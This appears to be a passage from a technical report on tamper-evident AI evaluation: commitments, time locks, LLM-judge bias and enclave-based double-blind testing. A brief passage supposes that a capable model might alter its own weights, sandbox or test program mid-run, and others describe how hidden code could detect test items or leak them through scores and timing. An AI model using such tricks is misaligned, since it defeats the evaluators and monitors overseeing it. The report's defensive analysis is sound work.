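The new arrangement gives much better evidence of autonomy, but it covers fewer systems. Only public models could take part, which excluded the full version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos and would have excluded the unreleased OpenAI model from February. Readers also have to trust that the organisers ran the programs as described, although the organisers published the code, logs and referee reports on 10 June to make that easier to check.

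The organisers kept the old format for an informal experiment open to everyone. They planned to release two more problems on 17 June and the solutions a week later. They also announced a third formal batch, to be created, tested and graded from August to October 2026 through much the same process as the second batch.

### Encryption is not commitment

First Proof sealed its solutions by encrypting them. Encryption hides a text but does not always bind the encrypter to it, because one encrypted file can decrypt to different texts under different keys.

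A very simple cipher makes this easy to see. Write the answers A to D as the numbers 0 to 3, and add a secret digit to each, going back to 0 after 3:

| | Answer key | Secret digits | Encrypted file |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the evaluator encrypted | A C D B | 1 3 2 2 | B B B D |
| What it later claims | D C D B | 2 3 2 2 | B B B D |

The encrypted file is the same in both rows, but the evaluator has changed the first answer from A to D by changing one secret digit. This cipher is a small version of the one-time pad, so the evaluator can choose digits that decrypt the file to any answer key of the same length.

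With AES-GCM, one of the most widely used encryption methods, an evaluator that chooses two keys beforehand can build a single file that opens without an error message under either key, to different contents. The contents will include some stray bytes, but formats such as PDF can hide those. The evaluator has to prepare the file this way from the start. Modern ciphers use short keys, so it can't find a key that opens an existing file to any text it likes.

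The evaluator should publish a salted hash of the plaintext (the readable text before encryption) and put the salt inside the encrypted file. Once the key is released, anyone can decrypt the file, recompute the hash and compare it with the published one. A second key that decrypts the file to a different text would give a different hash. A hash of the encrypted file would not detect a switched key, because the file is the same whichever key is used. Publishing a hash of the decryption key beside the encrypted file also works.

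Publishing the encrypted test alongside the plaintext hash gives everyone a copy of the test, and they need only a short key to read it. If the evaluator published only the hash, it could lose or delete the test file.

Abouzaid and colleagues state that the First Proof solutions they published are identical to the ones they encrypted on 5 February. They do not name the cipher or mention a hash of the plaintext when describing the procedure, so readers cannot tell from the description whether the encryption was binding. This mattered little here because experts can check a proof regardless of when it was written, and the organisers had nothing obvious to gain from swapping one correct proof for another. Swapping a multiple-choice answer key, however, could change the scores without leaving any mathematical evidence of the swap.

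### The LLM Olympiad

In *LLM Olympiad* (March 2026), Cruz and Aji propose applying the schedule to a recurring exam for language models. They borrow the idea from the International Mathematical Olympiad, whose organisers keep the problems secret until the contest.

The organisers first publish the input and output formats, the time limits and the scoring method. They then invite outsiders to propose tasks, and the organisers select some and seal them. Entrants don't even learn what types of task to expect, so they can't tune a model for, say, extracting data from reports. Each entrant submits a frozen model, and the organisers run every entry through the same program. Afterwards they release the tasks, the scoring code and the program. If they find a scoring bug, they have to disclose it, fix it and rerun every entry.

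Freezing is meant to stop developers from choosing their entry based on its results. Cruz and Aji cite a finding that one developer tested as many as 27 private variants on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, before releasing a model. A developer could still test 27 variants on its own before the Olympiad, but it would have to choose one before seeing any of the tasks.

For open-weight models, the organisers would run the model files on their own machines. For closed models, they would send the tasks to the developer's servers and rely on the developer's promise not to change the model during the exam. Cruz and Aji concede that this can't detect a developer that secretly passes questions to another system. They would list results for closed models separately, as having lower assurance. As a partial check, the organisers could send some items twice and look for inconsistent answers, though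 models sometimes give those even when the developer is honest.

The sealing step has the flaw described above, because the organisers publish "a hash of an encrypted archive", which commits them to the encrypted file but not necessarily to its contents. Hashing the plaintext with a salt would fix this with almost no extra work.

Cruz and Aji have not yet piloted their design. They suggest starting with five to ten tasks of 100 to 500 items each. Their timetable adds up to 13 to 18 weeks from the first call for tasks to the end of the evaluation, and the tasks would become public two to four weeks after the results. This seems feasible for a yearly event. The choice of tasks would probably affect the ranking a lot, because a handful of tasks can cover only a few abilities.

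### Committing to scores on a blockchain

A schedule can also lock in the evaluator's judgement. Many benchmarks use a language model as the judge, and it may favour some developers if it is told whose answer it is scoring. *Who Verifies the Benchmark?* (Pardasani and Singh, 2026) proposes that the judge commit to its score before it receives the developer's name.

The judge receives an anonymous answer, picks a score and a random salt, and sends a hash of the two to a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain jointly. The other side reveals which model wrote the answer only after the judge has sent the hash. The judge then submits the score and the salt, and a program on the ledger, called a smart contract, recomputes the hash. If the two hashes match, the contract records the score as verified.

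Pardasani and Singh tested whether names affect scores by having seven models judge answers from three models to 58 questions, once anonymously and once with the answering model named. Half the questions were factual and half about politics or preferences. On factual questions as a whole, names made little difference. The largest reported shift came on questions about the international contest over computer chips, where the judge GLM 5.1 raised its score for the Indian model Sarvam M by 7 points when the model was named (p = 0.025, where p is the chance of a shift at least that large if names had no effect).

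This evidence is weak. No model judged its own answers, which leaves 18 pairings of judge and author. Two of the 18 fall below the usual threshold of p = 0.05 on the political and preference questions, and one of 18 on the factual questions. With 36 comparisons, chance would produce about two. The chip result comes from a smaller subset of the political questions, and examining more subsets turns up more such results by chance. The paper is also inconsistent about signs. Its formula subtracts the named score from the anonymous one, which would make a rise negative, but the text describes positive gaps as rises. Pardasani and Singh call the study a pilot and want larger samples. Other research has found that judges favour certain models, so hiding names is sensible regardless of what this pilot can prove.

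Another limitation is that the protocol proves only that the judge sent its hash before the model's name appeared on the ledger, not that the judge didn't know which model it was judging. An operator who controls the judge could have told it the name earlier, or the judge might have recognised the model by its style.

A blockchain may not be needed. The Ramanujan Machine (2026), a research project on formulas for mathematical constants, used an ordinary web page for a similar purpose in July 2026. It posted formulas for AI systems to prove, kept its own proofs encrypted, and listed the SHA-256 hash and arrival time of each of more than 150 submissions. Anyone can see on the page that the last submission arrived almost three minutes after the deadline.

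The operator of a web page could quietly delete an entry or change its time. A public blockchain makes that very hard, as do the simpler timestamp services and independent servers described in the previous section. Unlike them, a blockchain can also run a contract that holds money and pays it out by a fixed rule without anyone's permission. Pardasani and Singh's contract checks hashes but does not use deposits. They ran it on Anvil, a program that simulates a ledger on a developer's own computer, so their trial shows that the software works but doesn't provide independent witnesses.

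### When someone refuses to reveal

Binding doesn't force the evaluator to open its commitment. An evaluator that discovers embarrassing errors in its items can say that it has lost the key. Similarly, a judge that regrets a generous score after learning the model's name can decline to reveal it. Pardasani and Singh do not say how to handle missing scores. If organisers drop them, judges can bias the average by choosing which scores to reveal.

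The simplest remedy is a rule, published in advance, that treats a missing reveal as a failure. Readers could disregard every score from a test whose evaluator missed its reveal date, and organisers could replace a judge that withheld a score and discard its other scores.

A deposit adds a financial penalty. The evaluator puts money into a smart contract or leaves it with a third party, and loses it if no valid opening arrives by the deadline, though forfeiting the money does not recover the test. The deposit has to be worth more than what the evaluator would gain by withholding the opening. A $10,000 deposit may be enough for a small research group, but a company with billions in revenue would hardly notice losing it.

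Sharing the decryption key among several holders makes the test recoverable. The standard method is Adi Shamir's secret sharing, from 1979. Suppose any two of five holders should be able to recover the key. The evaluator draws a straight line whose height at x = 0 equals the key, and gives each holder a different point elsewhere on the line. Any two holders can combine their points to find the line and therefore the key. One point alone is useless because a line can be drawn from it to any possible key at x = 0. Using a parabola instead of a line raises the requirement to three holders. Real systems do this with whole numbers modulo a large prime.

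The evaluator has to choose carefully how many holders are needed to open the test. If two are enough, two can conspire to open it early, but if all five are needed, any one of them can block the reveal. A dishonest evaluator could also hand out points that don't lie on one line, so evaluators should use a version of the scheme that lets holders check their shares without learning the key.

Time-lock encryption does without key holders that the evaluator has to choose. In 1996 Ronald Rivest, Shamir and David Wagner proposed a puzzle that takes a roughly predictable time to solve. The evaluator multiplies two large secret primes to get n, picks a starting number a, and hides the decryption key behind

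a^(2^t) mod n

Here "mod n" means the remainder after division by n. Anyone who doesn't know the prime factors of n has to square a, take the remainder, and repeat this with each result, for t squarings in total. Extra computers barely help, because each squaring needs the result of the one before. The evaluator can take a shortcut because it knows the primes. With the toy values n = 7 × 11 = 77, a = 2 and t = 10, an outsider squares ten times and gets 16. The evaluator first reduces the exponent 2^10 = 1,024 modulo (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60, which leaves 4, and then computes 2^4 = 16.

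The delay depends on how fast someone can do the squarings, which is hard to forecast. In 1999 Rivest published a puzzle that he expected to take about 35 years to solve. Bernard Fabrot, a programmer, solved it in 2019 after about three and a half years of computing on an ordinary processor. Anyone who can factor n can also use the evaluator's shortcut, so n has to be too large to factor before the reveal date.

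A newer method relies on a network instead of a long calculation. The members of drand, a group of organisations that jointly publish random numbers, sign a new value every few seconds. An evaluator can encrypt a file so that the network's signature for a chosen future moment will unlock it. This sets a precise release date, and nobody has to run a puzzle for months. However, enough members acting together could produce the signature early, and the file might stay locked if the network shut down before the date.

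Neither kind of time lock guarantees that the file contains the real test. An evaluator could encrypt meaningless data, and readers would find out only on the reveal date, when the contents failed to match the hash. They would then know that the evaluator had cheated or made a serious mistake, and the evaluator could forfeit a deposit in either case.

### What a reveal costs

Once the items are public, developers can train on them, so the test can't be reused as a hidden test. This was a considerable loss for First Proof because its questions were hard to replace. Abouzaid and colleagues estimate that a typical mathematician might produce only a few suitable questions a year, and the second batch also needed about three referees per problem. With a time lock, the evaluator can't postpone the release, even if it later decides that the test would be useful for another year.

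Evaluators lose less by revealing a test when they would have retired it anyway. But by then the models it scored may be out of use, and readers will have relied on the scores for a year or two without being able to check them. Evaluators can also open only a few items at a time from a Merkle tree, which keeps most of the test usable but lets outsiders rescore only the opened items. A full reveal works for a yearly exam if someone pays for new questions each year, but it works badly for a leaderboard that needs to reuse its items to compare models over several years.

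## How an enclave scores a model on data neither party sees

An enclave can provide evidence about a score without revealing the test. Suppose the evaluator with 500 items and the developer of a closed model agree to use an enclave on a rented cloud machine. The evaluator supplies the items and the grading code, the developer supplies the weights and the inference code (the program that runs the model), and the enclave should output only the score.

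### Starting the enclave

Either party can rent the machine and start the enclave. On recent chips the enclave is a complete virtual machine, which has its own operating system but shares hardware with others, so the parties can run mostly ordinary programs in it. In the design of Trask and colleagues, the party that starts the enclave can switch it off but has no other special power over it.

The software loads in layers, typically the firmware, then the core of the operating system, then the evaluation program. Each layer hashes the next one before handing over control, which is called measurement. The hashes go into a register that software can extend but not overwrite:

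new value = H(old value ‖ H(next layer))

If someone has tampered with the operating system, the hash of the altered version is in the register before that version runs. The altered system can add more hashes but can't remove its own. Returning the register to the expected value would require breaking the hash function.

The enclave then generates a temporary pair of keys. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but decrypting it takes the private key, which never leaves the enclave's memory.

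### What the chip signs

The evaluator and the developer each send the enclave a nonce, a random number that its sender uses only once. Each gets back an attestation of roughly this form:

report = Sign(measurements, H(temporary public key ‖ nonce))

Before sending anything, each party checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate, confirms that its own nonce went into the report, and compares the measurements with the values it expects.

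When the signed report includes the enclave's temporary public key, a dishonest cloud operator can't replace that key without invalidating the signature. If the report covered only the measurements, the operator could start a genuine enclave, pass its report to the evaluator and attach the operator's own public key. The evaluator would find every measurement correct and encrypt the 500 items with the operator's key, which would let the operator read them.

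The nonce stops anyone from reusing an old report. Suppose an attacker breaks into one enclave once and copies its temporary private key. Without a nonce, the attacker could keep showing that enclave's report to new evaluators and decrypt everything they sent. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes this gap in a system that Meta built to process WhatsApp messages in enclaves. The security firm found it before launch, and Meta now puts a random value from each new connection into the report. (If the private key never leaked, a replayed report would do much less harm, because nobody could decrypt what the evaluator sent.)

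Public-key encryption is slow for large files. In the AI audit protocol from *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025), each party therefore encrypts its files using faster symmetric encryption, and uses the enclave's public key only to send the symmetric key securely.

### From a hash to a known program

A matching measurement is of little use unless the evaluator knows which program the expected value stands for. If the developer supplies the value, the evaluator can confirm that software with that hash is running, but the software might contain a back door. Imamura (2026) points out in *Attestable Audit* that the evaluator then has to trust whoever supplied the value.

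Publishing the source code doesn't fully solve this, because the enclave runs a compiled program, and compiling the same source twice often produces two different files. *Attestable builds* (Hugenroth, Lins and colleagues, 2025) lists timestamps, the order of files on the disk and the name of the build folder among the causes. A reproducible build removes these differences, so anyone who compiles the source gets the same file, bit for bit, and therefore the same measurement. The evaluator can then read the source, compile it and confirm that the enclave is running that program, or leave this work to an auditor. Trask and colleagues note that a single honest rebuilder who publishes a different hash is enough to expose a substituted program, though somebody has to do the rebuilding.

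Reproducible builds take a lot of work. Debian, a large open-source operating system, needed twelve years to produce its first fully reproducible image. Steps that sign part of the software are especially hard to reproduce, because signatures usually need fresh random numbers and a private key that outsiders can't have. Hugenroth and colleagues instead have a separate enclave compile the program and attest that source code with a given hash produced a program with a given hash. In their tests, this added 42 seconds at the start and about 14% to the build time. The method also works for secret source code, but then the evaluator doesn't know what the code does.

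The measurement also covers only the parts of the system that its designers included. The WhatsApp system loaded some settings after the measurement, and Trail of Bits found that an insider could have used them to run malicious code while the attestation still looked valid. Meta now checks those settings strictly. The chip's firmware is closed source, so the parties have to trust the manufacturer for it.

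### Connecting a GPU

Large models need GPUs, the processors that do most AI calculations. Schnabl and colleagues found that a small Llama model ran about a hundred times slower in an enclave without a GPU than it did on one. NVIDIA's recent GPUs have a confidential mode that works with an enclave on the main processor. NVIDIA has published few details of this mode, so *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs how the mode works on the H100, largely by tracing the open parts of the GPU's driver software.

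When an H100 starts in this mode, it accepts only firmware that NVIDIA has signed. A firewall then blocks the host machine from the protected part of the GPU's memory and from most of its control registers. Gu and colleagues tried to read all of the roughly 4.2 million register addresses from outside and got non-zero values from 1,042. They ask NVIDIA to explain what those registers do.

The GPU and its driver, which runs inside the enclave, agree on a shared secret and derive 44 keys from it for different channels and directions. Software in the enclave sends the GPU a nonce, and the GPU returns its own signed report with hashes of its firmware and settings. The software checks the report against NVIDIA's certificates and published reference values before it lets the GPU start work. The evaluator can also check the GPU's report, or rely on the measured software in the enclave to refuse a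 GPU that fails the check.

Weights and prompts travel to the GPU over a connection that the host can tap. The main processor therefore encrypts them inside the enclave and places the encrypted data in a buffer in ordinary memory. The GPU fetches the data, checks that nobody has altered it and decrypts it into protected memory. The GPU returns its results the same way. A counter advances with every message, so an attacker can't replay an old one.

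The data has to be readable inside the GPU for the GPU to calculate with it. According to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), the H100 does not encrypt its memory or the direct links between several GPUs, while the next generation encrypts both. So the secrecy of the weights in an H100's memory depends on the firewall and on how hard it is to probe memory chips inside a sealed package. Gu and colleagues also found that the host can read some information about the commands sent to the GPU and can partly infer the size of some transfers from how long they take. This doesn't expose the prompts, but it could reveal when the GPU is working and roughly how much.

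The slowdown can be small. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), by Asad and Grunseid of the company Confidential.ai, reports a speed loss of about 1–3% on the newer B200 when the software was well configured and 30–40% with standard configurations. Encrypted transfers to one GPU ran at about 10 gigabytes per second, so loading 140 gigabytes of weights would take about 14 seconds. *ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) reports throughput overheads of 35–63% for a small model on an H200. The two results come from different GPUs and software, but configuration probably explains more of the gap than encryption does.

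### Running the test and shutting down

Once both parties have uploaded their files, the agreed program loads the model, gives it the 500 items, grades the replies and releases the score to the recipients the parties chose beforehand. When the enclave is then shut down, the chip destroys the key that encrypted its main memory, which makes anything left there unreadable. Any files on the disk are unreadable too, because the enclave encrypted them with keys that existed only in that memory. The H100's own memory isn't encrypted, so the GPU has to be reset, which deletes the session keys and clears the memory before the host can access it again.

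An attestation made at the start can't prove that the enclave later shut down, but the parties can check that the measured program is written to delete everything and stop when it finishes. If the enclave kept running, it would still protect the items and weights, but a flaw found later could expose them.

### Two parties inside one enclave

The protection described so far keeps the cloud operator from reading the items, but the developer's inference code runs inside the enclave and receives every item in plain text. If that code opens a network connection and sends the items to the developer, memory encryption will not stop it. The evaluator's grading code could copy the weights in the same way.

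Anyone who can log in to the enclave poses a similar threat. Schambach and colleagues point out that administrators of Kubernetes, a widely used system for managing cloud software, can open a session inside a confidential virtual machine and read its data. Their system gives decryption keys only to an application that has itself passed attestation, and disables the functions that let an administrator copy its memory.

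The two millionaires from the earlier example could both read a short program and see that it outputs only who is richer. But a developer's inference code and an evaluator's grading code may contain trade secrets, so neither party can simply show its code to the other. Trask and colleagues address this by combining mock interfaces, dual approval and restricted redaction.

A mock interface is a fake model or fake test in the same format as the real one. Each party can download the other's mock and write code against it without seeing the real model or test. If the model has a standard interface, a description of that interface can replace the mock. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, describe an early trial of mock interfaces in 2024, in which the model's architecture was still visible to both sides.

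Dual approval means the enclave runs a piece of code only after both parties have reviewed and approved it. PySyft, open-source software from the non-profit OpenMined, manages the submissions and approvals. Policies attached to a submission can, for example, restrict the code to one named dataset or allow it to run only once. OpenMined's *Syft Code Policies* explains that PySyft includes only a few such policies, which work alongside manual review. Approval alone doesn't contain code that a reviewer has misjudged, and according to GitLab's *CVE-2026-31220* (2026), PySyft versions up to 0.9.5 ran approved code without proper isolation. The 2026 pilot used a later version.

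Each party can redact the secret parts of its code. A tool called syft-restrict then confirms that the hidden lines call only functions on an allow-list. The allowed functions are basic operations from open-source deep-learning libraries, such as adding two arrays of numbers, and none of them can reach the network or write data anywhere that would let it leave the enclave.

Suppose a hidden part of the inference code computes

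y = W₂ · max(0, W₁ · x)

where x is the question in numerical form and W₁ and W₂ are arrays of weights. The evaluator can see that this part takes in x and returns y, and has the tool's confirmation that the hidden lines use only permitted operations. It doesn't see the order of the operations or the sizes of the arrays, which might be the trade secret. Trask and colleagues argue that if no permitted function can send data out, then hidden code built only from those functions can't either.

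### How information could still get out

The argument works for direct exits if the list is right and the tool catches every way of calling a function that isn't on it. Deep-learning libraries are large, and functions that look harmless may write logs, save files or load a saved model in a format that can run code stored inside it. Two functions can also be safe separately but unsafe together. For example, hidden code might leave the items in a temporary file that visible, approved code later includes in its output. The 2026 pilot couldn't restrict all of the developer's code in this way, so its allow-list has not yet had a full trial.

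A more basic problem is that the developer can use ordinary arithmetic to hide a message in the agreed output, which also leaves the enclave. The developer's hidden code could search the items for a certain phrase and, if it appears, give nonsense answers to the last 20 items. A model that would have scored 71% would then score about 68%. A developer that knows its model's usual score well can infer that the phrase was there.

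How much can leak this way depends on the size of the output. A whole number from 0 to 500 has 501 possible values, so it carries at most

log₂ 501 ≈ 9 bits

By a common estimate, English text contains about one bit per letter, so a 400-letter item contains about 400 bits. Extracting one item through the score would take at least 45 runs and would usually spoil the developer's own score. The same score printed with 16 decimal places could carry about 50 bits per run, so the program should release only the number of correct answers.

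The model's full replies could carry far more, because the developer's hidden code could copy all 500 items into them, lightly disguised. Only the evaluator should therefore receive the replies. But if the evaluator's hidden code can read the weights directly, and not just send the model questions, a long output to the evaluator could contain parts of the weights. The parties therefore need to agree on who receives each output, how large it can be, and which functions the code may call.

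Hidden code could also leak test data through timing, for example by multiplying large arrays for an extra second whenever a particular phrase appears. The code would call only permitted functions, but someone watching the machine from outside might notice the delay. This matters more when the developer's own company runs the cloud, as Google did in the 2026 pilot. A crash can also act as a signal, and an error message might quote the test item that caused it. The program can reduce these leaks by releasing its result at a fixed time and replacing every error message with the same short code, though the host could still observe some of the activity.

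Schnabl and colleagues run the model and the audit code in a sandbox, a restricted area inside the enclave, and release a single aggregate result. A sandbox with no network access would still contain the code if someone had put an unsafe function on the allow-list by mistake, so it makes sense to use both a sandbox and an allow-list. Data can still leak through scores and timing, but this seems tolerable for most benchmarks, because a developer that wants to train on a test needs the text of many items, and a few bits per run won't supply it.

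The allow-list also does little to detect cheating in the hidden code, because a rule that recognises test questions and treats them differently from customers' questions can consist entirely of permitted arithmetic. Trask and colleagues suggest that their arrangement can give both parties confidence in the result as well as its privacy, but the allow-list mainly helps with privacy.

Imamura proposes a different way to check secret code. An open-source auditing program reads the code inside an enclave and releases only its verdict and a hash of the code. An attested build then links that code to the program that will run. The auditing program could, for instance, search the whole codebase for ways that data from the test items can reach the network, instead of judging functions one by one. The verdict's reliability depends on the auditing tool, and the developer could run many audits and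 show only the favourable ones. The evaluator should therefore specify the audit in advance. So far Imamura's prototype has only checked the syntax of Python scripts and run a standard security scanner on them.

### Software that changes or contains mistakes

Attestation identifies the software that was loaded but doesn't check whether it is correct. The scoring program described earlier, which had a bug that rejected many correct answers, would have passed attestation, and the enclave would have run it as written and signed the result.

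The measurements also miss later changes in memory because, as Imamura explains, they cover only the initial state at launch. Linux has a separate system that hashes files as programs open them and adds the hashes to a protected log, but someone can alter a program directly in memory without changing any file.

If the enclave is measured only at launch, the recorded hash stays the same even if the model later alters its weights, its sandbox or the program that runs the test, so the machine keeps running. Trask and colleagues speculate that if a very capable model tried this, the hash would no longer match and the machine would halt at once. For that to happen, someone would have to build a monitor that measures those parts again during the run and stops the machine if they change. That seems feasible for weights and program code, which should stay constant, but much harder for the working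 memory, which changes with every word the model writes.

### Checking the test against its commitment

An enclave can confirm that the evaluator has brought the test it committed to. Suppose the evaluator published c = H(r ‖ data) months ago. It now uploads the salt r and the test file through the encrypted channel. Before the model receives any item, the agreed program recomputes the hash and stops if the result differs from c. It also hashes the weights. After the run, it writes a short statement:

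d = (c, hash of the weights, hash of the code, 355 out of 500)

The program asks the chip for a new attestation that includes H(d). It uses the hash rather than d itself because the attestation report's free field holds only 64 bytes on common chips. The parties publish d and the attestation report. Any reader can then recompute H(d), check the signature and the measurements, and look up c in the timestamped record without seeing any test items. If everything matches, the score came from the test that the evaluator sealed on the recorded date.

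Schnabl and colleagues similarly bind the hashes of the model, the audit code and the dataset to the result, and publish the attestation in a public log that nobody can rewrite. In *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026), the enclave attests the hash of each private input before the calculation begins, and later attestations refer to that hash. The paper describes these hashes as revealing nothing about the inputs, but a short answer key would still need its salt.

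The published attestation doesn't need a nonce from each reader because it certifies a finished calculation, not a live connection. However, if the manufacturer later stops trusting that version of the chip's firmware, the attestation will fail verification and the parties will have to rerun the test.

The program should also require every item in the committed file to be scored. Otherwise the evaluator could leave out 20 items and the hash would still match. Repeated runs are harder to rule out. Many models answer differently each time, so the parties could run the test ten times and publish only the best score. The enclave starts each run with an empty memory, so it has no record of earlier runs. The program could register each run in a public log before starting it, so that readers can see any run whose score was never published.

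## Enclave evaluations that have been run

Most enclave evaluations so far have used an open model, a public test or both, so a leak would have harmed nobody. They still give some idea of how much an enclave slows a model down and how much work the evaluation takes. A pilot by Google DeepMind and several partners in the summer of 2026 was the first to put a developer's private weights and an evaluator's private prompts in the same enclave.

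### GPT-2 and five rows of biology

In 2024 OpenMined ran a small trial with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. Trask and colleagues believe it was the first practical test of NVIDIA's H100 enclave for an AI evaluation between two organisations. The trial used GPT-2, a small open model from 2019, in place of Anthropic's private models, and five rows of CAMEL-bio, a public biology dataset, in place of the institute's confidential tests.

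Each organisation kept its asset on its own servers, along with a mock version. The enclave ran on a third machine in Microsoft's Azure cloud, with an AMD processor and an H100. A researcher wrote the evaluation code against the mocks, and both organisations reviewed and signed it. The enclave then fetched the real model and data, ran the test and sent the result only to that researcher.

Writing, approving and running the evaluation took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on one call. Moving the files, running the model and returning the result took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that time (about 4%). The team also wanted to measure how long each organisation took to get internal approval, but the published assessment does not include a figure. The 28 minutes therefore probably exclude much of the human work.

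The team published no score, and five questions would have been too few to produce a useful one. The review was also easier than a real one would be, because GPT-2's architecture is public and both sides could see all the code. Even so, participants found that they had to deal with a lot of technical detail. They suggested something like the padlock icon in a web browser, which shows that a connection is secure so that people don't have to read the certificates.

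### Attestable Audits

The Cambridge prototype from Schnabl and colleagues (2025) is designed to convince people outside the evaluation as well. In its central step, described in the previous section, an enclave runs the audit and publishes an attested result. The protocol adds an optional step before the audit and a step after it.

The first allows for models that don't fit into the enclave. Quantisation shrinks a model by storing each weight with fewer bits, for example 4 instead of 16. The developer sends the full model M to an enclave, which produces the smaller version M_q and attests to the hashes of both. Outsiders can then confirm that M_q came from M without seeing either.

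After the audit, another enclave serves the model to users. It checks the model's hash against the published attestations and stops if they don't match. Each reply comes with an attestation that links the model, the prompt, the reply and the audit result. If a model that passed its audit gives a dangerous answer, the user can take the attestation to a regulator as evidence.

This would help with the confusion over versions of o3 described earlier. However, the protocol lets a developer audit M_q and then serve M. The attestations prove that M_q came from M, but quantisation can change a model's answers, so a score for M_q is only an estimate of M's score.

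The team built the prototype on AWS Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's enclave technology, without a GPU. It used a 4-bit version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta with 8 billion parameters. The model answered 500 prompts from each of three public benchmarks, which covered multiple-choice questions (MMLU), summarisation and toxic language (ToxicChat). The team then repeated the tests without an enclave:

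| Set-up | Tokens per second | Cost per 100,000 tokens | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave, 4 processor cores, 4-bit model | 1.84 | $5.80 | 51.4% |
| No enclave, 4 cores, 4-bit model | 2.04 | $2.61 | 52.6% |
| No enclave, 8 cores, 4-bit model | 3.54 | $3.01 | 48.6% |
| No enclave, L40S GPU, 16-bit model | 202 | $0.12 | 58.9% |

The enclave made the model about 10% slower on the same number of cores. It roughly doubled the cost, because the team had to rent a larger machine and leave some of its cores to the host system.

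Running without a GPU added far more to the cost. Inference in the enclave cost $5.80, about 48 times the $0.12 it cost on a GPU. The paper's summary says the prototype cost 21.7 times as much as GPU inference, but that figure is for an ordinary processor without an enclave, which cost $2.61. At the enclave's speed, 500 replies of 200 tokens each would take about 15 hours, compared with roughly eight minutes on the GPU. Schnabl and colleagues expect an enclave-capable GPU to bring the overhead down to as little as five times. The GPU measurements in the previous section suggest that it could be much lower.

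The enclave doesn't seem to have affected the scores. With 500 questions, the standard error is about 2.2 percentage points, so chance can easily explain the differences between the three 4-bit runs. The GPU run scored higher because it used the full-precision model and a different context size, which is the amount of text a model can take in at once. The size of that gap is unclear because the paper gives both 54.6% and 58.9% for the GPU run. The higher figure probably leaves out answers that the grading program couldn't read. Leaving them out raises the enclave's score from 51.4% to 57.4%, so the like-for-like gap may be between 1.5 and 3 points instead of 7.5.

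On the other two benchmarks, summaries generated in the enclave scored 0.47 for similarity to the reference texts, compared with 0.58 for those generated on the GPU. The rate of toxic replies was 2.4% in the enclave and 2.6% on the GPU. Unlike the other trials, this one has real published scores, but the model and the benchmarks were already public.

### Cove

An audit may involve more than two parties. For instance, the grading might depend on a third company's private model, or a regulator might want to confirm that the evaluator used an approved test. Existing systems use a protocol built for one arrangement of parties, so adding a participant requires working out again who has to verify what.

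*Cove*, a framework from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, instead assembles audits from reusable attested steps. One enclave might prepare the model, a second score it and a third serve it to users, with each step checking the previous one's attestations. The framework's examples include confidential benchmarks and a scheme for two parties to verify each other's capabilities. Its team released the code and ran a confidential benchmark from start to finish on Intel's TDX enclave technology through the cloud service Phala.

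Standard steps should save engineering work, and parties could reuse reviews of unchanged steps. The parties would still have to agree on what each step does, and a longer chain contains more software that could be flawed.

### The 2026 double-blind pilot

On 27 August 2026 Google DeepMind announced a double-blind evaluation of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which Isaac and colleagues call the first for a proprietary model of its class. "Double-blind" here means that the evaluator can't see the weights and the developer can't see the prompts. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* explains that two organisations tested the model separately. One was the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit that launched in January 2026 under Miles Brundage, a former policy research lead at OpenAI. The other was Singapore's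 AI Safety Institute.

AVERI used prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark that the industry consortium MLCommons runs privately. The prompts were designed to elicit harmful replies on subjects such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech and self-harm. They came from a reserve set that no model had processed, so they couldn't have leaked through an earlier test. Their writers had worked under strict non-disclosure terms, and MLCommons had not shared the prompts widely even within its working groups. Singapore's institute used its own private set, designed to elicit content that would be harmful in Singapore's context.

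According to the technical report by Trask and colleagues, the AILuminate test ran on a single Google Cloud machine with an Intel TDX processor and one H100 GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory. The machine ran PySyft alongside Google's software for serving Gemini. The weights entered the enclave uncompressed, so they probably take up less than 80 gigabytes. Even a description of the hardware can reveal something about a secret model, though Google presumably didn't mind, since Flash-Lite was the cheapest model in its family and had been generally available for a year.

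AVERI encrypted the prompts before the run and decrypted the replies afterwards, and its staff graded them. The full replies left the enclave, but only AVERI could read them. No attestation covers the grading, because it happened outside the enclave. A human grader can judge a borderline reply better than a simple program can, but anyone relying on the result has to trust AVERI's judgement and record-keeping.

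According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance*, AVERI then gave Google a confidential report containing qualitative findings and some small-scale numbers. Such a report could reveal prompts if it described them in too much detail, and the enclave cannot control what the evaluator writes. Brundage said AVERI took no payment for the work. AVERI refuses cash from leading AI companies but accepts free use of models from several of them, including Google DeepMind.

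The partners published no score from either evaluation. Trask and colleagues do not give the number of prompts or the running time, and they do not mention publishing a hash of the test or an attestation that outsiders could check. The public can therefore learn almost nothing from the pilot about how safe Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite is. The pilot is useful as a test of keeping two real secrets during one run.

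Trask and colleagues cite a 2023 NVIDIA blog post for their estimate that the enclave adds less than 5% computing overhead, and did not measure the overhead in the pilot. The measurements in the previous section ranged from about 1% to 63%, depending on the GPU, the model and the configuration. The overhead probably mattered little in the pilot, because even at 63% a ten-minute run would take about 16 minutes.

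### What kept the prompts secret

In the intended design, the evaluator's prompts stay secret unless the cloud operator and the chip manufacturer collude. The pilot fell short of this in three ways, all of which Trask and colleagues acknowledge.

Google's software for running Gemini contains proprietary functions, and replacing them with open-source ones would have been too large an engineering job. AVERI therefore couldn't inspect all the code or restrict all of it to an allow-list. This left open the risk, described earlier, that the developer's own code would send the prompts out. Google's model server didn't need the network, because it communicated through a local socket, a channel between programs on the same machine. But such a program can still open a network connection or write a prompt into a log file unless the software around it prevents this. AVERI knew about the uninspected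 code and accepted the arrangement. The technical report doesn't mention whether Singapore's institute did the same.

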